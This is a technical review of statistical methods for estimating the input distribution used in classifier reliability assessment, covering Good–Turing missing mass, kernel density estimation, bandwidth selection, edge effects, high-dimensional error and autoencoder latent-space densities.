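For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.092. Later work tightened the bound on how far the missing mass differs from its average, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states the newer result. Combining this result with McAllester and Schapire's bound on f₁/n halves the added term to 0.046, so log A's missing mass is below 0.056 with 95% confidence.

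The typical error is much smaller than these guarantees. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts Good–Turing's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 10,000 inputs, that is a typical error of about 0.008. It also shows that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n, or a typical error of about 0.005 here, so there is little room for improvement. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error. They report an improvement in over 96% of runs with at least as many samples as classes. That success rate may not carry over to a fine partition, which has far more cells than inputs.

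An error of 0.008 matters little when the missing mass is 0.9, but it is far too large for an assessor trying to show that the missing mass is below 0.0001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator is guaranteed to become accurate in relative terms as data accumulate. If f₁ is zero, the estimate is also zero, which gives the assessor the same false certainty as an empty count. Even when f₁ is zero, the tighter bound above would reach 0.0001 only after about two billion inputs.

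A fresh sample can bound the missing mass with far less data. The assessor fixes the list of occupied cells, then checks where new inputs fall. Each new input lands outside the list with probability equal to the missing mass. If 30,000 independent inputs all land inside the list, the missing mass is below 0.0001 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for tests that show no failure. This works only if the cells are coarse enough that new inputs keep landing in listed ones.

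### Unseen behaviour in software testing

Software testers use the same estimate. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs and runs a program on them to find crashes and security holes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey, where each input is an animal and each path through the program, for example, is a species. The number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the probability that the next input takes a new path. In tests on six open-source programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimate's bias was reasonably low and shrank as inputs accumulated. This held even though the fuzzer chose its inputs partly by what earlier ones had found, which broke the assumption that inputs are independent.

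*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if each kind of error counts as a separate species and no error has appeared, the missing mass is an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error. This is because any input that exposes an error must then belong to an unseen species. A classifier, however, can also fail in occupied cells, so the missing mass limits only what the empty cells contribute to λ. A fuzzer's missing mass describes the inputs the fuzzer generates, so it applies to users' inputs only if the fuzzer follows the operational profile.

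Software testing also has two kinds of empty cell, since a part of a program that no test has reached may be unreachable or just not reached yet. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes that static analysis cannot determine which parts are unreachable in real programs. It proposes testing statistical estimators of maximum coverage on artificial programs with known answers, and checking whether their results change with the choice of sampling unit.

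An assessor with a driving log should calculate the Good–Turing estimate with more than one sampling unit, because near-copies can make it too low. If the logger saved every frame twice, no cell would hold exactly one input, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. Suppose that 1,000 of the van's 100,000 frames are alone in their cells, but 30,000 lie in cells that only one of its 200 trips entered. Counting by frames gives an estimate of 0.01. Leaving out a whole trip at a time gives 0.30, which is the better estimate of how much of the next trip will fall in empty cells.

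### Dividing the total among the empty cells

Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all the empty cells. It does not show how many of those cells inputs can reach, or which ones. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) therefore estimates the total probability of unseen types and the number of unseen types separately.

Gale and Sampson call the obvious choice, an equal share for every unseen type, "very unsatisfactory" even when the number of unseen types is known. Equal shares are worse for cells, because inputs may be unable to reach most of them. In log B, dividing a probability of 0.90 equally among nearly 10^8 empty cells gives each about 0.000000009. If inputs can reach only 100,000 of those cells, the reachable ones get 0.0009 in total instead of 0.90, and the rest goes to cells that no input can reach.

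A better division needs an assumption about how the cells are related. Gale and Sampson recommend estimating each unseen type's share from the frequencies of its parts. Their example is a grammatical scheme with 1,944 possible types of noun phrase, of which 74 occurred in a sample of 34,204 phrases. Twelve types occurred once, so the missing mass is 0.00035, and equal shares would give each unseen type 0.00000019. Gale and Sampson instead multiplied the frequencies of each type's features, such as singular or plural, and scaled the products to add up to the missing mass. The type that includes "my son and he" received about 0.000005, and the type that includes the exclamation "These dead!" received about 0.000000001. The ranking is sensible, though Gale and Sampson concede that individual values will be wrong where features depend on each other.

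The van's assessor could treat coarse cells in the same way. If roadworks signs make up 2% of inputs and rainy nights another 2%, the product for roadworks on a rainy night is 0.0004 before scaling. But road crews often work at night, so the true figure may well be higher. Pixel cells can't be split into roughly independent parts, because the brightness of one pixel depends heavily on that of its neighbours.

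For images, the usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that an empty cell close to many recorded inputs is more probable than one far from all of them. A kernel density estimate makes this assumption. Before using one, an assessor can estimate how much of the missing mass lies close to the data. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends Good–Turing for this purpose by replacing cells with balls around the recorded inputs. The share of inputs with no other input within a distance r estimates the probability that the next input will lie farther than r from every record. Suppose that in log B this share is 5% when r is ten cell widths. Occupied cells hold about 10% of the probability, so roughly 85% lies in empty cells within ten widths of a record, where nearby records can inform the estimate. The remaining 5% lies farther away, and its division among cells depends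 almost entirely on the smoothness assumption.

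## How does kernel density estimation assign probabilities to cells?

Kernel density estimation applies the smoothness assumption by centering a bump of probability, called a kernel, on each recorded input and averaging the bumps. A cell far from every recorded input therefore receives almost no probability.

For records X_1 to X_n, each a list of d numbers, the estimated density at a point x is

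f̂(x) = 1/(n h^d) · Σ K((x − X_j)/h), summed over j from 1 to n.

The kernel K is the shape of the bump, usually the Gaussian bell curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. Widening a bump by a factor of h in each of d directions multiplies its integral by h^d, so the formula divides by h^d to bring the integral back to 1. Dividing by n then makes the whole density integrate to 1. According to *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017), the choice of kernel makes little difference to the error, while the bandwidth matters much more.

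Zhao and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, print the factor as 1/(nh), which is correct only in one dimension. On their unit square, with h = 0.2, it would make the cell probabilities add up to about 0.2 instead of 1, and λ would be five times too small. Their results suggest that the error is only in the printed formula. With the printed factor and a standard Gaussian bump, the density could not exceed 0.80 anywhere, so λ could be at most 0.0024, which is 0.80 times the plain average of the cell failure probabilities. They report 0.0049. The software probably used the right factor or rescaled the total, but anyone who codes the formula as printed will get wrong answers in more than one dimension.

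A single h treats all directions alike, which makes no sense if one coordinate is a speed and another a distance. Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, therefore advises rescaling the coordinates to equal variance first. The more general solution replaces h with a d × d matrix H:

f̂(x) = (1/n) Σ |H|^(−1/2) K(H^(−1/2)(x − X_j)),

where |H| is the determinant. The bumps can then be narrow in one direction and wide in another, or tilted where two coordinates rise and fall together. Setting H to h² times the identity matrix gives back the first formula. The matrix has d(d+1)/2 entries to choose, which is 3 in two dimensions and 136 in sixteen. Zhao and colleagues name this choice as one of two main difficulties in high dimensions, the other being the cost of computation.

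### Choosing the bandwidth

A bandwidth that is too small leaves a spike on every record, and one that is too large blurs real features away. The best value depends on the true density f, which nobody knows, but cross-validation gets round this. The integrated squared error is

∫(f̂ − f)² = ∫f̂² − 2∫f̂ f + ∫f².

The last term does not depend on h, so the assessor can drop it. The integral in the middle term is the average height of f̂ at a new input. To estimate it, she removes each record in turn, builds the density from the others, and reads off its height at the removed record. She then picks the h with the lowest value of

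∫f̂² − (2/n) Σ f̂_(−j)(X_j),

where f̂_(−j) is the density built without record j. If she left the record in, it would sit under its own bump and the narrowest bandwidth would always win. Zhao and colleagues chose h = 0.2 by trying a grid of values with cross-validation.

This safeguard fails when the data contain copies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, cross-validation chooses a bandwidth of zero when there are ties, because a removed record's twin still places a bump at the same point. With Gaussian bumps and a large sample, the formula above chooses zero in two dimensions once more than a third of the records have an exact twin. In eight dimensions, about 3% is enough. Video frames are only near-copies, so they pull the bandwidth down without making it zero. The van's assessor should therefore leave out whole trips instead of single frames.

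A quicker method is to calculate the bandwidth that would be best if the data were normally distributed. In one dimension this is 1.06σn^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation. Sheather (2004) traces such rules to work on histograms in the late 1970s and credits Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) with making them popular for kernel estimates. Barnard and a co-author compared bandwidth rules on pattern-recognition tasks and found that Silverman's rule was competitive on most tasks and dimensions.

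In two dimensions, the normal rule sets the bandwidth to σn^(−1/6). Coordinates on the unit square cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the rule gives a bandwidth below 0.2 for any dataset of more than 244 points. For 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 0.25, it gives 0.08. A bandwidth of 0.2 looks wide, since this rule already tends to blur densities with several peaks.

Absolute error is a better target than squared error for cell probabilities, because half the integrated absolute error is the total variation distance, which limits the error in the probability of any cell or group of cells. Devroye (1997), in *Universal smoothing factor selection in density estimation*, describes a method that keeps the absolute error to at most about three times that of the best bandwidth, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. This holds for every density in any number of dimensions,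 but the error can still be large when even the best bandwidth does badly. The choice of target may not matter much in practice. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that the bandwidths that minimise absolute and squared error at a given point are nearly equal in all dimensions.

### From a density to a cell probability

The estimated probability of a cell is the integral of f̂ over it, one of the uses of kernel estimates that Devroye and Machell (1985), in *Data Structures in Kernel Density Estimation*, list. With Gaussian bumps and a box-shaped cell, the integral has an exact form. If the cell runs from a_k to b_k in direction k, then

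p̂_i = (1/n) Σ_j Π_k [Φ((b_k − X_jk)/h) − Φ((a_k − X_jk)/h)],

where X_jk is coordinate k of record j and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Each bracket is the share of the bump that lies between the cell's two walls in one direction.

Zhao and colleagues approximate a cell's probability by multiplying the density at its centre by its volume. Their 250 × 250 cells have sides of 0.004 and a volume of 0.000016, so a central density of 2 gives a probability of 0.000032. The error here is negligible, about 0.003% for a cell directly under a bump. But when cells are as wide as the bandwidth, the approximation overstates the share of a bump in its own central cell by 4% in one dimension and by 93% in sixteen.

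The more serious problem on the unit square is the bandwidth, which is 50 times the side of a cell. A bump is only 0.02% lower one cell away from its centre, and 2% lower ten cells away. A circle one bandwidth in radius covers about 7,850 cells but holds only 39% of the bump. The estimates for two adjacent cells therefore cannot differ by more than about 10%, whatever the data. No cell can receive a probability above 0.000064, four times an equal share, even if every record lies inside it.

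The estimate therefore can't distinguish between neighbouring cells. Zhao and colleagues chose the cell size from the distance between the two classes and the bandwidth from the spread of the data, so the two need not match. The 62,500 cell probabilities contain roughly as much detail as a grid of a few dozen cells.

Kernel density estimation can misjudge a classifier's reliability when failures are concentrated in a narrow region. Suppose no input ever falls in a gap five cells wide between two classes, running the full height of the square, and inputs are uniform everywhere else. The kernel estimate still gives the gap about 2% of the probability, almost as much as if inputs fell there too. A classifier that often fails in the gap would look less reliable than it is. The opposite error occurs at a narrow peak of common inputs, because the estimate spreads most of the peak's probability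 over the surrounding cells.

### Probability lost at the edges

Bumps near the edge of the input space extend past it, and the probability outside belongs to no cell. The loss is easy to work out for uniform data. A bump centred at a distance x from the left side of the square has a share Φ(−x/h) beyond that side. Averaging over all positions gives

∫ Φ(−x/h) dx ≈ h/√(2π) = 0.0798 for h = 0.2,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The right side loses the same amount, which leaves 1 − 0.1596 = 0.8404 inside. The vertical direction keeps the same fraction, so the square as a whole keeps 0.8404² = 0.706, and 29% of the probability falls outside.

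If the classifier failed equally often in every cell, this would make λ 29% too low. The loss should be smaller in Zhao and colleagues' example because their data are densest near the middle. Neither their formulas nor those of Dong and colleagues include a correction.

The simplest correction divides every cell probability by the total, 0.706, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For uniform data with a true density of 1, the expected estimates are as follows.

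| Position | Uncorrected density | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| Middle of a side | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Corner | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Rescaling makes the cell probabilities sum to 1 but doesn't correct how probability is spread across the cells. The corner cells still get about a third of their true probability, and the central cells now get 38% too much. A classifier that fails mostly in unusual conditions, near the edges of the space, would still look more reliable than it is.

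A better method is reflection, in which the assessor adds a mirror image of the data across every side and corner. This returns the probability that would otherwise fall outside the square, so the estimate for uniform data is correctly flat. Reflection also forces the estimated density to level off at the edge, which causes an error if the true density is rising or falling there. A square needs eight mirror images, and a cube in eight dimensions needs 6,560.

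Another method stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, estimates the density there and converts the estimate back. *Sensitivity-Aware Density Estimation in Multiple Dimensions* (2025) cites a version by Geenens that stretches the interval with the inverse of Φ. A third method changes the shape of the bumps near the edge. *Kernel Density Estimation and Convolution Revisited* (2025) cites one example, the beta kernels of 1999, which stay inside the interval.

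For images, edge loss can be extreme. Black is the lowest brightness value, so half of a bump centred on a black pixel lies below the valid range. An MNIST digit has hundreds of black pixels, and each one halves the share of the bump that remains in the space of possible images.

### How the error depends on the number of dimensions

The estimate at x is an average of n bump heights, so its expected value is the height expected from a single record. Writing the record's position as x − hu gives

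E f̂(x) = ∫ K(u) f(x − hu) du.

For small h, the term f(x − hu) is close to f(x) minus a part proportional to h plus a part proportional to h². The part proportional to h averages to zero because the bump is symmetric. For a Gaussian bump, what remains is

bias ≈ (h²/2) ∇²f(x),

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives of f in the d directions. It is negative at a peak and positive in a valley, so the estimate lowers peaks and fills in valleys. Close to an edge the part proportional to h no longer cancels, and the bias is of order h instead.

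The variance comes from the square of one record's height, which is h^(−2d)K² evaluated at (x − X)/h. Its average is about h^(−d) f(x) ∫K², since the bump covers a volume proportional to h^d. Averaging over n independent records gives

variance ≈ f(x) ∫K² / (n h^d).

The mean squared error therefore has the form A h⁴ + B/(n h^d), where A and B don't depend on n or h. Setting its derivative to zero gives h^(d+4) = dB/(4An). The best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+4)), and the error that remains is proportional to

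n^(−4/(4+d)).

Chen gives the exponent for this error as 2/(d+4), which is actually the exponent for its square root. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, no estimator has a faster worst-case rate for densities with bounded second derivatives. Halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times in eight and 1,024 times in sixteen.

In two dimensions, a kernel estimate can be much more precise than counting. With 1,000 uniform records on the unit square, a cell contains an average of 0.016 records, so counting has a relative standard error of about 790%, compared with about 3% near the centre for the kernel estimate with h = 0.2. But the kernel estimate's accuracy depends on f being smooth on the scale of h. If the inputs instead form a Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the central cell has a true probability of 0.000255,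 while the kernel estimate averages 0.000051. More records would not remove this bias unless the bandwidth also shrank.

The rate alone says nothing about how much data is enough. A common benchmark asks how many records a Gaussian estimate needs at the peak of a standard normal density for the relative mean squared error to fall to 0.1, a typical error of about 32%. Here the error has an exact formula:

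[(1+h²)^(−d/2) − 1]² + (1/n)[(h²(2+h²))^(−d/2) − (1+h²)^(−d)].

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Choosing the best h for each d gives these sample sizes.

| Dimensions | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 223 |
| 6 | 2,790 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 16 | 15 billion |

Scaling up by the rate alone, without the constants A and B, gives much lower estimates of how many records are needed. *The curse of dimensionality*, a set of course notes, does this and finds that 100 records in one dimension correspond to about 63,000 in eight. The same rule would turn the four records in the first row of the table into 28 in eight dimensions, but the exact answer is 43,700.

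Even these figures are for an easy case, the peak, where records are most plentiful. The relative variance is inversely proportional to f(x), so at the same bandwidth, a cell with a hundredth of the peak density has 100 times the relative variance. Carnegie Mellon University's notes call precise estimation hopeless in high dimensions and suggest settling for an estimate that finds the regions with large amounts of probability. This may be enough to sort data into groups, but nearly half of the van's failures occur on rainy nights, a region with little probability.

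### What the bootstrap leaves out

Zhao and colleagues also estimate the variance of each cell's probability, using the bootstrap. They re-estimate the density from each of B resampled datasets, compute the variance of the B density values at the cell's centre, and multiply it by the square of the cell's volume.

This procedure measures how much f̂ would vary between samples, but all the rebuilt densities are blurred in the same way as the original, so they scatter around the blurred density, E f̂, rather than the true density, f. Chen points out that a bootstrap confidence interval therefore covers the blurred density, and covers the true one less often than its confidence level implies.

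In the Gaussian cluster above, 1,000 records give the central cell a 95% interval of about 0.0000503 to 0.0000516, but the true probability is 0.000255. An assessor who looked only at the interval would think the estimate was accurate to within about 1%, when it is about a fifth of the true value.

A well-chosen bandwidth narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At the best h, where the derivative of the error is zero, the squared bias is d/4 times the variance. The bias is then 0.7 standard errors in two dimensions, 1.4 in eight and 2 in sixteen. If these proportions hold at a cell's centre, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 89%, 71% and 48% of the time, respectively.

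One remedy is to use a bandwidth below the best one, so that the bias becomes small relative to the variance. The intervals are then wider but more honest. Another is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Doubling the bandwidth multiplies the h² bias by four, so the combination

(4/3) f̂_h(x) − (1/3) f̂_2h(x)

cancels it. Chen recommends a related correction, applied inside each bootstrap round so that the interval includes the correction's own uncertainty. These methods assume that h is already small compared with the features of the density. In the cluster example, the combination raises the central cell's estimate only from 0.000051 to 0.000063. It can also produce negative values, which make no sense as probabilities.

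The bootstrap also multiplies the computation. Direct calculation evaluates every bump at every cell, so 10,000 records and 62,500 cells take 625 million evaluations, and 200 bootstrap rounds take 125 billion. On a regular grid, the assessor can instead count the records in each square and blur the counts with a fast Fourier transform, which takes roughly a million steps per round. This works only in a few dimensions, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For higher dimensions, Zhao and colleagues point to a method by Backurs and colleagues whose time per query grows more slowly than the number of records. They also suggest updating the density from live data during operation, with a detector for sudden changes in use, but none of these methods reduces the number of records needed.

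### Kernel densities of driving data

Kernel density estimation suits driving scenarios better than images because a few numbers can describe a scenario, such as the speed of the car in front and how hard it brakes. De Gelder and co-authors apply it to scenario parameters in *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (2021) and *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022) to generate realistic scenarios for assessing automated vehicles.

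To draw a scenario from a Gaussian kernel estimate, the tester picks a recorded scenario at random and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the bandwidth. If the speed has to be 80 km/h, for example, she picks each record with a probability proportional to the height of its bump at 80, and then draws the other parameters. Scenarios drawn without a constraint already occur at their estimated frequencies, so the share in which the vehicle fails estimates λ without cells or weights. Errors in the density still affect the result, because they change which scenarios she draws.

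*How Much Data is Enough?* (2017) estimates how much real driving such densities need by fitting kernel densities to records of relative distance, relative speed, speed and acceleration, and adding data until the density almost stops changing. For one driver, this took about 77 minutes of driving for relative distance and 260 minutes for relative speed. At ten records a second, that is about 46,000 and 156,000 records, each for a one-dimensional density.

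The benchmark above needed only four records in one dimension, but those records were independent, whereas driving records taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. The study also measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. Carnegie Mellon University's notes reject this measure for this kind of work because the tails dominate it, though an assessor who cares about rare conditions might prefer a measure that is sensitive to the tails. A density that has stopped changing can still be wrong. If the bandwidth is too wide, the estimate settles on a blurred version of the true density, and if the driver never met snow in those hours, the estimated density for snow stays close to zero.

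### Data that vary in only a few directions

The sample sizes in the table assume data that spread out in all d directions. Images vary in far fewer directions; Pope and colleagues estimate 7 to 13 for MNIST. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension* (2018) bounds the error of kernel estimates in terms of this smaller number. It defines a "volume dimension" from how fast the probability of a small ball falls as its radius shrinks. If a ball of radius r holds a probability of about r^k, then about nh^k records lie within reach of a typical bump, however many coordinates each record has. For data on a smooth surface, dividing by h^k instead of h^d gives the rates already known for estimating a density along the surface.

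This helps estimate how common one image is relative to another, but it doesn't give usable probabilities for pixel cells. An ordinary Gaussian bump spreads in all 784 directions, and almost all of them lead away from anything that looks like a digit. If a cell is twice as wide as the bandwidth, a bump centred in it keeps 68% of its probability inside the cell in each direction. Over 784 directions, the share that stays in the cell is 0.68^784, or about 10^(−130). Nearly all the remaining probability goes to cells that no image can reach. Rescaling to correct for this would require a list of the reachable cells, which nobody has.

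Cross-validation can fail here too. Carnegie Mellon University's notes give the example of points that lie exactly on a circle in the plane. A circle has no area, so the density on it is infinite, and the cross-validation score is lowest at a bandwidth of zero. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 100 points on the circle gives the score a clear minimum at a sensible bandwidth.

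The simplest solution in the notes is to fix h and treat the blurred density as the target. The blurred density is exactly the distribution of an input plus Gaussian noise of width h. With h fixed, the largest error shrinks like √(log n / n) in any number of dimensions, although the constant can be very large when h is small. The assessor gets a reliable estimate of a noisier profile than the one she asked for. Whether it can stand in for the real profile depends on whether the classifier fails more often on noisy inputs. According to the notes, it also isn't clear how to choose h.

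### Other density estimators

Bernstein polynomials avoid edge loss because they build the density from smooth functions confined to the unit cube. *Bernstein Polynomial Model for Nonparametric Multivariate Density* (2019) compared a Bernstein estimate with a standard kernel estimate on simulated two-dimensional samples and found the Bernstein estimate between 1.3 and 3 times as efficient. That gain is useful on a unit square, but small compared with the growth in the table, where going from two dimensions to four multiplies the required data by about twelve.

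Larger savings come from assuming something about how the coordinates depend on each other. If they were independent, the density would be a product of d one-dimensional densities, each easy to estimate. A forest model, which Carnegie Mellon University's notes describe, lets chosen pairs of coordinates depend on each other directly, provided that the links form no loops. The density is then

f(x) = Π f_j(x_j) × Π f_jk(x_j, x_k)/(f_j(x_j) f_k(x_k)),

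where the first product runs over the coordinates and the second over the linked pairs. Nothing in it has more than two dimensions. If light and rain were linked, and rain and speed, the model would allow light and speed to be related only through rain. It would be wrong about a driver who slows down at night whatever the weather.

Vine copulas extend this approach. A copula describes the dependence between coordinates separately from the distribution of each one. A vine builds the full dependence from pairs of coordinates, first directly and then given the values of other coordinates. The usual simplifying assumption is that the form of this conditional dependence is the same whatever those values are. The assessor then again needs only two-dimensional estimates, but the assumption fails if, for example, rain affects speed differently by day and by night.

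Normalizing flows need no such restriction. A flow is a neural network T that turns inputs into simple Gaussian noise and can run backwards without losing information. The density of an input is

f(x) = g(T(x)) |det J(x)|,

where g is the Gaussian density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of T at x. The determinant accounts for how much T stretches or squeezes space near x. Training adjusts T to make the recorded inputs as probable as possible, and the assessor can estimate a coarse cell's probability by generating inputs and counting how many fall in it. The smoothness assumption is still there, but the network's design and training determine it, and it is harder to inspect than a bandwidth. In regions with few records, the density depends mainly on how the network happens to extrapolate.

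## What does a density in an autoencoder's latent space measure?

None of the estimators above gives usable probabilities for small cells of pixel space. Zhao et al. and Dong et al. therefore compress each image into a short code and estimate the density of the codes. They reason that an image's label depends on its features rather than its individual pixels. Their method gives a probability distribution over codes, but the reliability model needs probabilities for regions of images, and the two match less closely than the procedure assumes.

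### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder g turns an image x into a code z = g(x), and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. If the code is much shorter than the image, the networks have to drop some detail.

A good reconstruction does not show that an image resembles the training data. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, points out that with a larger latent space and flexible networks, the encoder and decoder together copy any input.

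In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder produces a distribution q(z | x) over codes for each image, usually a Gaussian bump whose centre and width depend on the image. The designer also chooses a prior p(z), a distribution that the codes should follow overall, usually the standard normal. Training minimises the average over all images of

reconstruction error + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018), the second term limits how much information passes through the code and lets the model generate new images. To generate one, the user draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

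### Encode, fit and decode

Zhao and colleagues train a VAE with codes of 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10. They encode every image and divide the latent space into cells smaller than the separation between classes, as they did on the unit square. In the latent space, that separation is 0.1003 for MNIST and 0.1947 for CIFAR10, and the cell sizes are 0.100 and 0.125. They then fit a kernel density to the codes to estimate each cell's probability.

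They estimate how often the classifier fails in a latent cell by working in pixel space. They sample many codes from the cell, decode each into an image, and draw a norm ball around that image. They then estimate how often the classifier fails within each ball, and use the average over the balls as the cell's failure probability.

Dong and colleagues encode each recorded image and compute the kernel density at its code, without using latent cells. They then decode the code into what they call a "clean" image and draw one ball around it, weighted by the density at the code. The ball's radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR10. They also apply this method to their simulated underwater vehicle, where each image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values, each code has 8, and each ball has a radius of 0.06.

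Most latent cells are still empty. If the MNIST codes ranged from −3 to 3 in each of their eight dimensions, there would be 60^8, or about 1.7 × 10^14, cells with sides of 0.1 for 70,000 digits. By the earlier benchmark, CIFAR10's 60,000 images are also far too few for a kernel estimate in 16 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues note that compression doesn't reduce the number of cells to test, because robustness is defined over regions in pixel space.

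### What the kernel density estimates

Let A_i be a latent cell. The kernel density estimates P(g(X) in A_i), the probability that the next input's code lands in A_i. This is also the probability of a region of images, namely all those that the encoder sends to A_i. If the assessor uses the centre of q(z | x) as the code, every image has exactly one code. These regions therefore don't overlap and leave no gaps, so

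λ = Σ P(g(X) in A_i) × P(failure | g(X) in A_i).

This sum is exact even for a poor encoder. The second factor in each term is the failure probability on the real inputs whose codes land in the cell. Zhao and colleagues instead use the failure rate in balls around decoded images, so their weights and failure rates describe different sets of images.

### Why a latent cell is not a norm ball

Many images share each code. An encoder that reduces 784 pixel values to 8 numbers leaves about 776 directions in which an image can change without changing its code. Some of these changes are only noise, but others matter. Pope and colleagues estimated ranges for the intrinsic dimensions of MNIST and CIFAR10 that include 8 and 16 respectively, so codes of those lengths may be too short to hold all the real variation.

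The decoder has to choose one image for each code, and it cannot restore detail that the code lacks. Suppose the encoder keeps one feature of an image and drops ten background values, which vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The decoder sets each of them to its average, 0.5. A ball of radius 0.1 around the decoded image covers 0.4 to 0.6 in each background value, a fifth of the range. It therefore holds at most

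0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

of the inputs in the latent cell. If the cell has a probability of 0.01, the ball has a probability of at most 0.000000001.

The underwater images probably show the same effect. Dong and colleagues report a reconstruction loss of 0.003048 on test images. If this is the mean squared error per value, with values scaled from 0 to 1, the typical error is √0.003048, or 0.055, almost as large as the ball's radius of 0.06. An image lies inside its own ball only if all 196,608 of its values are within 0.06 of the reconstruction. If the errors are normally distributed, more than a quarter of the values would differ by more than 0.06. Most of the recorded images would then lie outside the balls that represent them.

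Dong and colleagues judge from example pictures that their reconstructions keep the essential features of the objects and blur the less important background. That may be true for a human viewer, but a classifier can fail because of the background. Suppose a latent cell with a probability of 0.01 contains stop signs, and a tenth of those images show raindrops on the lens, which the decoder removes. If the classifier fails on half of the images with raindrops and on no others, the cell's true failure probability is 0.05, so the cell adds 0.0005 to λ. Tests around the clean images might find no failures.

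Norm balls can also overstate the classifier's failure rate, if it handles ordinary images well but fails on noisy ones. Most images in a norm ball have random noise in every pixel, which a camera may never produce. The encoder may even map some of these images to other latent cells.

Lost detail can also put two classes in one latent cell. If the decoder blurs the small digits on a speed-limit sign, signs for 30 and 80 may have nearly the same code, even though their images are well separated in pixel space. A single label for the cell would then be wrong for some of its images.

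To check for part of this problem without labels, an assessor can encode and decode images the autoencoder did not train on and count how many lie inside their own balls. If few do, the tests provide little evidence about the inputs the weights describe.

### Changing the latent coordinates

Even without lost detail, a density in the latent space depends on how the autoencoder happens to scale its codes. Suppose f is an invertible function that gives every point x a new position f(x). The density at the new position is

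p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, as for a normalizing flow, and its determinant is the Jacobian. Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it pushes them together, the density rises.

In one dimension, the Jacobian is the slope of f. Suppose the codes z follow a standard normal distribution, and the assessor relabels each code as y = e^z. This compresses the axis below z = 0 and stretches it above. The slope is e^z, which equals y, so the new density at y is the old density at z divided by y.

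| | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density on the z axis | 0.242 | **0.399** | 0.242 |
| Position on the y axis | 0.368 | 1 | 2.718 |
| Density on the y axis | **0.658** | 0.399 | 0.089 |
| Region on the z axis | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Same region on the y axis | 0.223 to 0.607 | 0.607 to 1.649 | 1.649 to 4.482 |
| Probability of the region | 0.242 | 0.383 | 0.242 |

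The point of highest density moves from z = 0 to z = −1, but the probabilities of corresponding regions stay the same. But if the assessor draws new cells of equal width on the y axis, the most probable cell changes too. A cell 0.1 wide on the y axis has a probability of 0.066 around y = 0.368 (z = −1) and 0.040 around y = 1 (z = 0). A cell 0.1 wide on the z axis has probabilities of 0.024 and 0.040 at those points. Both sets of figures are correct, and they differ because cells of equal width on one axis have unequal widths on the other.

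An ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error is the same with either axis. If the encoder produces y instead of z, and the decoder first converts y back to z, every rebuilt image is unchanged. The prior in a VAE limits the choice of axis, but the decoder can still turn equal steps in the latent space into unequal changes in the image.

This affects the weights that Dong and colleagues use, since they assign latent densities to balls of equal size in pixel space. The formula above does not apply directly to an encoder that shortens its input, because such an encoder is not invertible. The decoder, however, maps the 8-dimensional latent space onto an 8-dimensional surface in pixel space. If no two codes decode to the same image, the density per unit of area on that surface is

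p(z) / √det(JᵀJ),

where J is now the decoder's matrix of derivatives. Suppose two codes have equal latent density, but a small step in any direction changes the image twice as much near the first code as near the second. The density on the surface near the first is then lower by a factor of 2^8 = 256. With 16 dimensions, the factor is 65,536. Two balls of equal size should therefore have very different weights, but the latent density gives them the same one.

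The version by Zhao and colleagues avoids this error. It assigns each probability to a whole latent cell and averages the failure rates of balls from inside that cell, so changing the latent coordinates doesn't change the weights, provided the cells are transformed with them. It still has the problem of lost detail.

### Why not use the prior?

The codes of real images often don't follow a VAE's prior, even though training pushes them towards it. The prior may therefore be an inaccurate profile, although a standard normal prior would make the probability of any latent cell easy to calculate.

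Their actual distribution is the aggregate posterior,

q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z | x_i),

the average of the bumps for all N training images. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the "hole problem", in which regions with high density under the prior have low density under the aggregate posterior. Training almost never produces codes in these regions, so the decoder gets hardly any practice there.

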